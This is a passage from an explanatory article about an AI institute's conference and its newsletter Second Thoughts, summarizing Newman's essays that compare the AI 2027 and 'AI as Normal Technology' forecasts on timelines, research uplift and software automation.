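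The conference invites a varied group of guests, but they don't always engage with people unlike themselves. Lambert complained that everyone was totally convinced that AGI was coming soon, that nobody talked about how the models work, and that China's rise in open models got less attention than he had expected. Mowshowitz, at the same conference, complained that session after session on jobs, privacy and democracy rested on the unstated assumption that AI would stall not far above its present level. Both could be right, since Lambert spent the weekend debating timelines and Mowshowitz avoided those debates whenever he could. The freedom to skip sessions makes for good conversations, but it also lets guests spend two and a half days with people who share their interests. Another guest told people that he worked for a rogue AI, and they responded with polite confusion. Mowshowitz concluded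 that guests disagreed strongly on some issues but nobody discussed those disagreements.

He also offers a less flattering explanation for the harmony at the 2025 conference. He thinks politics outside it had turned so far against regulation that almost any measure with a chance of passing looked good to both accelerationists and people worried about AI. If so, the political climate had already created the alliance, and the conference made it visible.

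Most of what is known about the conference's effects comes from guests, and the institute published much of it. Second Thoughts ran both of Pariser's accounts and Leicht's essay, and chose which of the 350 guests in 2025 to ask for reflections. It also linked to Lambert's complaints and to a piece by Shakeel Hashim, editor of the newsletter Transformer, who saw a vast distance between The Curve and the rest of the world. Specific stories such as Weingarten's are better evidence than general praise. But the organizers could learn more by asking every guest for a few forecasts and policy opinions on Friday and again on Sunday, and publishing the changes, which they do not appear to have tried.

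The drawback of the Chatham House Rule is clearest in Newton's 2026 report. Newton knows which speakers wanted a limit on intelligence but may not name them. Their support would mark an important change if they included Perault or a lab executive, but much less of one if they were all safety advocates, particularly at a conference where Newton had heard nobody call for faster development two years before. Without the rule, though, the speakers might have kept the idea to themselves, and Newton thinks that what they said among friends may preview a more public debate.

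## Second Thoughts, the institute's newsletter

### A new name and its writers

Newman was writing the newsletter before the institute existed. Under its old title, "Am I Stronger Yet?", it carried his essays on what AI could do. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (February 2025) proposes that AI advances fastest when people find unnatural ways of doing things. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who later debated at The Curve, shared the essay with his own subscribers.

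The new title refers to the founding essay's plan to wait for rival interpretations and then compare them. On the about page, Newman calls announcements, research papers and quick reactions "first thoughts" and says there are far too many to keep up with.

Newman is the main writer, with occasional guests such as Pariser and Leicht. The about page doesn't commit him to a schedule or give a subscriber count. When he announced the institute in Second Thoughts, he promised more writing, including pieces by Stinebrickner-Kauffman and Weinberg.

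The newsletter's forecasts are Newman's, and Stinebrickner-Kauffman may not share them. Very little in his essays is identifiably hers. He thanks her for collaborating on the announcement and for feedback on later pieces, and he credits her with one observation about AI, the irony that language models can recall far more facts than people can and still routinely get facts wrong. Her newsletter profile describes her work as "helping society navigate the AI transition", which is compatible with almost any forecast. She also interviewed Joe Allen at the 2025 Curve, but the interview doesn't show that she agrees with him.

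### The promised comparison

Newman wrote two essays, one on AI 2027 and one on *AI as Normal Technology*, instead of the four-way comparison promised in the founding essay. They explain why well-informed people might be decades apart, but neither discusses the Epoch interview, so they do not directly explain the contrast between 3 years and 30 that had frustrated him.

In *When Decades Become Days*, Newman looks for the assumptions behind a short timeline. The main one is that AI will speed up its own development until research moves 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI's help. Researchers now have more ideas for training models than they can test, because each test means training a model, which is expensive. Newman shows how a superhuman AI could reach that speed. It might choose experiments that teach 10 times as much, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid the bugs that would have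 wasted half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Multiplying 10 by 5 by 2 by 25 gives 2,500. Newman thinks any one of these steps would be remarkable.

AI's abilities would also have to become less uneven. Lifland told Newman that a model learning to run large coding projects would pick up fuzzy skills, such as noticing that it is on the wrong track, and that these would carry over to other work. Nearly all the learning would also have to happen inside the lab. Newman's counterexample is Waymo, whose self-driving cars began honking at one another at night when they filled a rented parking lot in San Francisco. The developers had evidently not foreseen this and discovered it only by running a lot of cars.

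Finally, people would have to start the process without much help from AI. In the scenario, a "superhuman coder" makes progress five times as fast. If AI did 80 percent of an engineer's work instantly, the remaining 20 percent would still limit the engineer to a fivefold gain. Research also needs chips and data, so overall progress would speed up by less. Newman concludes that AI would have to automate much more than 80 percent of the work, or choose better experiments than today's experts.

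*Lab vs. Life*, in Second Thoughts, covers the case for slow AI progress. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes progress as a loop. Someone invents a training method, someone builds a product on it, people adopt the product, and organizations and laws adjust. The inventors need lessons from all these stages before they can get much further. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, surpassed every human in three hours. Waymo has spent about 20 years developing self-driving cars because it has to test each version on real roads. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

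Newman reduces the slow view to "one prediction and one choice." The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is to keep people in charge even when handing over control becomes tempting. Together, the essays also suggest a narrower question about how much an AI can learn in a lab that will still work outside it. If it can learn nearly everything that way, Waymo is a poor guide to the future.

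A reader of the second essay disputed the Waymo example. High schoolers learn to drive in a few tens of hours, the reader argued, so self-driving cars were slow to spread because the technology wasn't good enough. This is a strong reply because, if it is right, the slow spread of weak AI is little evidence of how fast strong AI would spread. Newman had partly anticipated it by suggesting that a flexible enough AI might adapt to a job, so employers would not have to reorganize the job around the AI.

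The Princeton authors also made two testable predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance plays such a large part in both that trained people already do about as well as anyone could. Newman replies that AI might have a large effect even without superhuman insight, because it is fast and easy to copy. AI 2027, for example, describes a scenario in which an army of AI researchers watches every training experiment and stops the poor ones early, which frees computing power for the rest.

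### What AI was bad at

One of the institute's early gatherings was a dinner about what people can do that AI can't. The guests included a senior staff member from a leading lab, an economist, an investor, the founder of an AI agents startup and the head of a nonprofit. In an account of the dinner for Second Thoughts, *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, Newman complains that people predict AI will soon do everything humans do without having described what that is.

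One of the post's examples is planning a child's summer, which would require an AI to ask several busy people the right questions, follow up, and keep track of hundreds of constraints such as camp dates and age limits. Another is building a business, which would require it to choose an idea, hire people and avoid being scammed. Newman uses these and other cases to list abilities that AI seemed to lack, including managing complexity, knowing one's own limits, judgment and insight. The guests broadly agreed that learning and memory were among the biggest barriers, and that overcoming them would take significant changes in how AI systems are built. These were informed opinions from one conversation among people Newman had chosen, and the group did not test any models.

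The post opens with a joke by Jack Morris that AI may solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it can reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston.

In the comments, a mathematician objected to the joke, arguing that proving such a conjecture would require complexity management, judgment and creativity, abilities that Newman thought AI lacked, unless an AI did it by brute force. If that is right, an AI that can prove such a conjecture without brute force has several of the missing abilities, at least in mathematics. It may still lack them elsewhere, because judging which proof to attempt may have little in common with judging whom to hire.

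Newman raised that possibility himself in August 2025. In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, he wrote that he didn't know what AI was missing and suspected that "judgment" and "insight" were crude labels for many different skills. He also doubted that the models of the time could pick up new ideas from a few examples, since they struggled with the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from a couple of examples.

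Newman's instinct was that AI would not quickly progress from solving hard mathematical problems to solving them with insight, though he added that this "could be cope." When the models of 2025 solved very difficult FrontierMath problems, they mostly did it by recalling an obscure theorem or grinding out a long answer, not by finding an elegant solution. He thought this mattered because much of the value of a proof lies in what mathematicians learn while looking for it.

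### Software work

Newman's most original argument draws on his forty years of writing code. He thinks a large project is more than a series of small ones. In *35 Thoughts* he says that when he finishes part of a project, he has more than the code he set out to write. He may also understand the problem a little better, have found a handy way to test something, or have a faint doubt that will later combine with twenty others to make him rethink the whole approach. An AI agent that forgets everything at the end of each subtask gets none of this. In October 2025 Newman promised an essay on the theme, with the working title "A Project is Not a Sequence of Tasks", in a note published with Pariser's account of The Curve.

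Training makes the problem worse. Developers let a model attempt a practice task and adjust the model according to whether it succeeded, which yields roughly one bit of information per attempt. That is workable for tasks that take minutes, but a month-long project yields only about one bit a month.

Three months later, Newman wrote at length about the best evidence against his position. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) describes programmers who delegate their work to AI and spend their own time improving the tools the AI uses. Liu Xiaopai, who works mostly alone in Beijing, reported having one or two dozen products that make money and earning more than $1 million a year in profit. To name a new product, Liu has Claude Code generate 10,000 possible web addresses overnight and check which are available.

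Jesse Vincent, another of these programmers, wrote down his working habits as "skills" for Claude, including one for creating more skills. Claude tests a new skill by finding a task it cannot do without the skill, then trying again with the skill installed. A Microsoft team built a similar system, Amplifier, and used it to improve Amplifier itself. Paul Payne, an engineer on the team, wrote that the end of his kind of programming was "months, not years" away.

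Newman's confidence was "shaken, but not yet broken." He still expected full automation of software engineering to take years. The teams were working on small, new projects, while most engineers maintain large, old ones. They had picked tasks that suited their tools, and they might have been exceptional even without AI. The evidence also came mostly from their own reports. Newman discloses that the Amplifier team's manager, Sam Schillace, was his co-founder at Writely.

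He listed signs that would show this way of working was spreading, such as many more teams adopting it, ready-made toolkits replacing homemade ones, and use on large projects. He expected a major impact once it took hold in the frontier labs. Judging by the few reports he had, that had not happened yet. Cost was also an obstacle, since some teams spent thousands of dollars a day on AI. But he noted that the cost of running AI was falling at least tenfold each year.

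Elsewhere he expected the effects to come more slowly. Engineers who worked ten times faster would not make Microsoft Office ten times better, and customers might not want updates ten times as often. He thought the first visible result would be a wave of fast-moving startups.

Newman's idea that AI gets furthest where success is easy to measure has held up well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) compares the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time. On some easy-to-check tasks, that length was about 20 times the figure from METR's standard tests; the writer had expected about 4 times. On ordinary internal tasks at AI companies, it was shorter than in METR's tests. A single figure for the length of tasks AI can complete is therefore not much use to an employer who doesn't know which kind of task it describes.

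### Checking AI 2027 in 2026

Newman returned to the two camps in spring 2026 with a Second Thoughts post, *Is AI 2027 Coming True?* The AI 2027 team had graded its own forecast and found events moving about 65 percent as fast as predicted. Newman argued that the most important part of the forecast was "uplift", how much AI speeds up AI research, which the team itself estimated at only 17 percent of what it had predicted.

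Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the figure was misleading because they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start. Suppose, for example, they had thought that AI was making research 1.6 times as fast and would soon make it 2.2 times as fast, a gain of 0.6. They later decide that the true figure was 1.1 at the start and is 1.7 now. Uplift has then risen by only 0.1 from the old starting point, or 17 percent of the forecast gain, but by the full 0.6 from the corrected one. Kokotajlo said that uplift had in fact grown at about the expected rate, but from a lower level.

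Newman inserted two corrections and wrote that he should have contacted them before publishing. In 2025 he had sought such feedback, trying out his ideas about AI 2027 on the forum LessWrong, where Kokotajlo and Lifland commented at length, and having Narayanan and Kapoor review the essay on their work. A newsletter meant to explain other people's disagreements depends on checking with those people, and Newman got a central number wrong the one time he is known not to have done so.

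Lifland and Newman also disagreed about how to interpret the labs' revenue. Lifland thought that revenue, which had overtaken the scenario's forecast, should count for much more than anecdotes about companies struggling to use AI. Newman replied that roughly $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic combined was "crazy high" for such a young technology and "crazy low" for models with such good benchmark scores. If Newman is right about the models' hidden weaknesses, revenue should keep lagging behind their benchmark scores.

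Lifland also objected to Newman's claim that the two views make the same predictions until "strong AGI" arrives, which would mean that no earlier evidence could distinguish between them. Newman changed this to say that they do not diverge "much". Another reader thought Newman had made the view that AI is a normal technology too easy to confirm. This reader would not call AI normal even if it generalized poorly, spread slowly and never became radically superhuman. Newman's summary risks making the camps look closer than they are, because he counts a very large change as evidence for the normal-technology view.

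### Reconciliation or opinion?

The paired essays of 2025 set out the competing views fairly and give readers specific things to look for, but most of the other essays argue Newman's own position. He thinks some forecasters expect AGI unrealistically soon because they underestimate the skills that long projects require. But he does expect it to arrive eventually. When a reader asked why he considered a singularity, a point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition, almost certain within a few decades, he pointed to an essay he had written the previous December. His position falls between the two camps, so a reader could easily mistake it for a neutral one.

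The rival teams later compared their views without Newman in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with co-authors including Kokotajlo and Lifland. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan, of Princeton, expect gradual economic growth. Newman linked to the article in his 2026 post.

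### Where the forecasters stand now

The "3 years" in Newman's original puzzle was a simplification. In the LessWrong discussion *comments on ai 2027*, a critic asked why the scenario was named for 2027 when the project's median dates for a superhuman coder ran from 2028 to 2033. The reply was that 2027 was roughly the year each forecaster thought most likely. The median, the date with even odds on either side, falls later because delays could be very long.

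According to the AI Futures Project, by early 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had made a similar change. That milestone is the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up its AI ones. The project planned to revise its forecasts every quarter, so these dates may have changed again.

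Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their framework. They renamed their own newsletter AI as Normal Technology and planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026.

In 2026, Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, gave a 25 percent chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. One reader offered to bet against it. In his Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*, Alexander uses "diffusion gap" for the time between AI being able to do those jobs and AI actually doing half of them. If the gap is long, AI 2027 could be right about what AI can do while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly most people's work changes.
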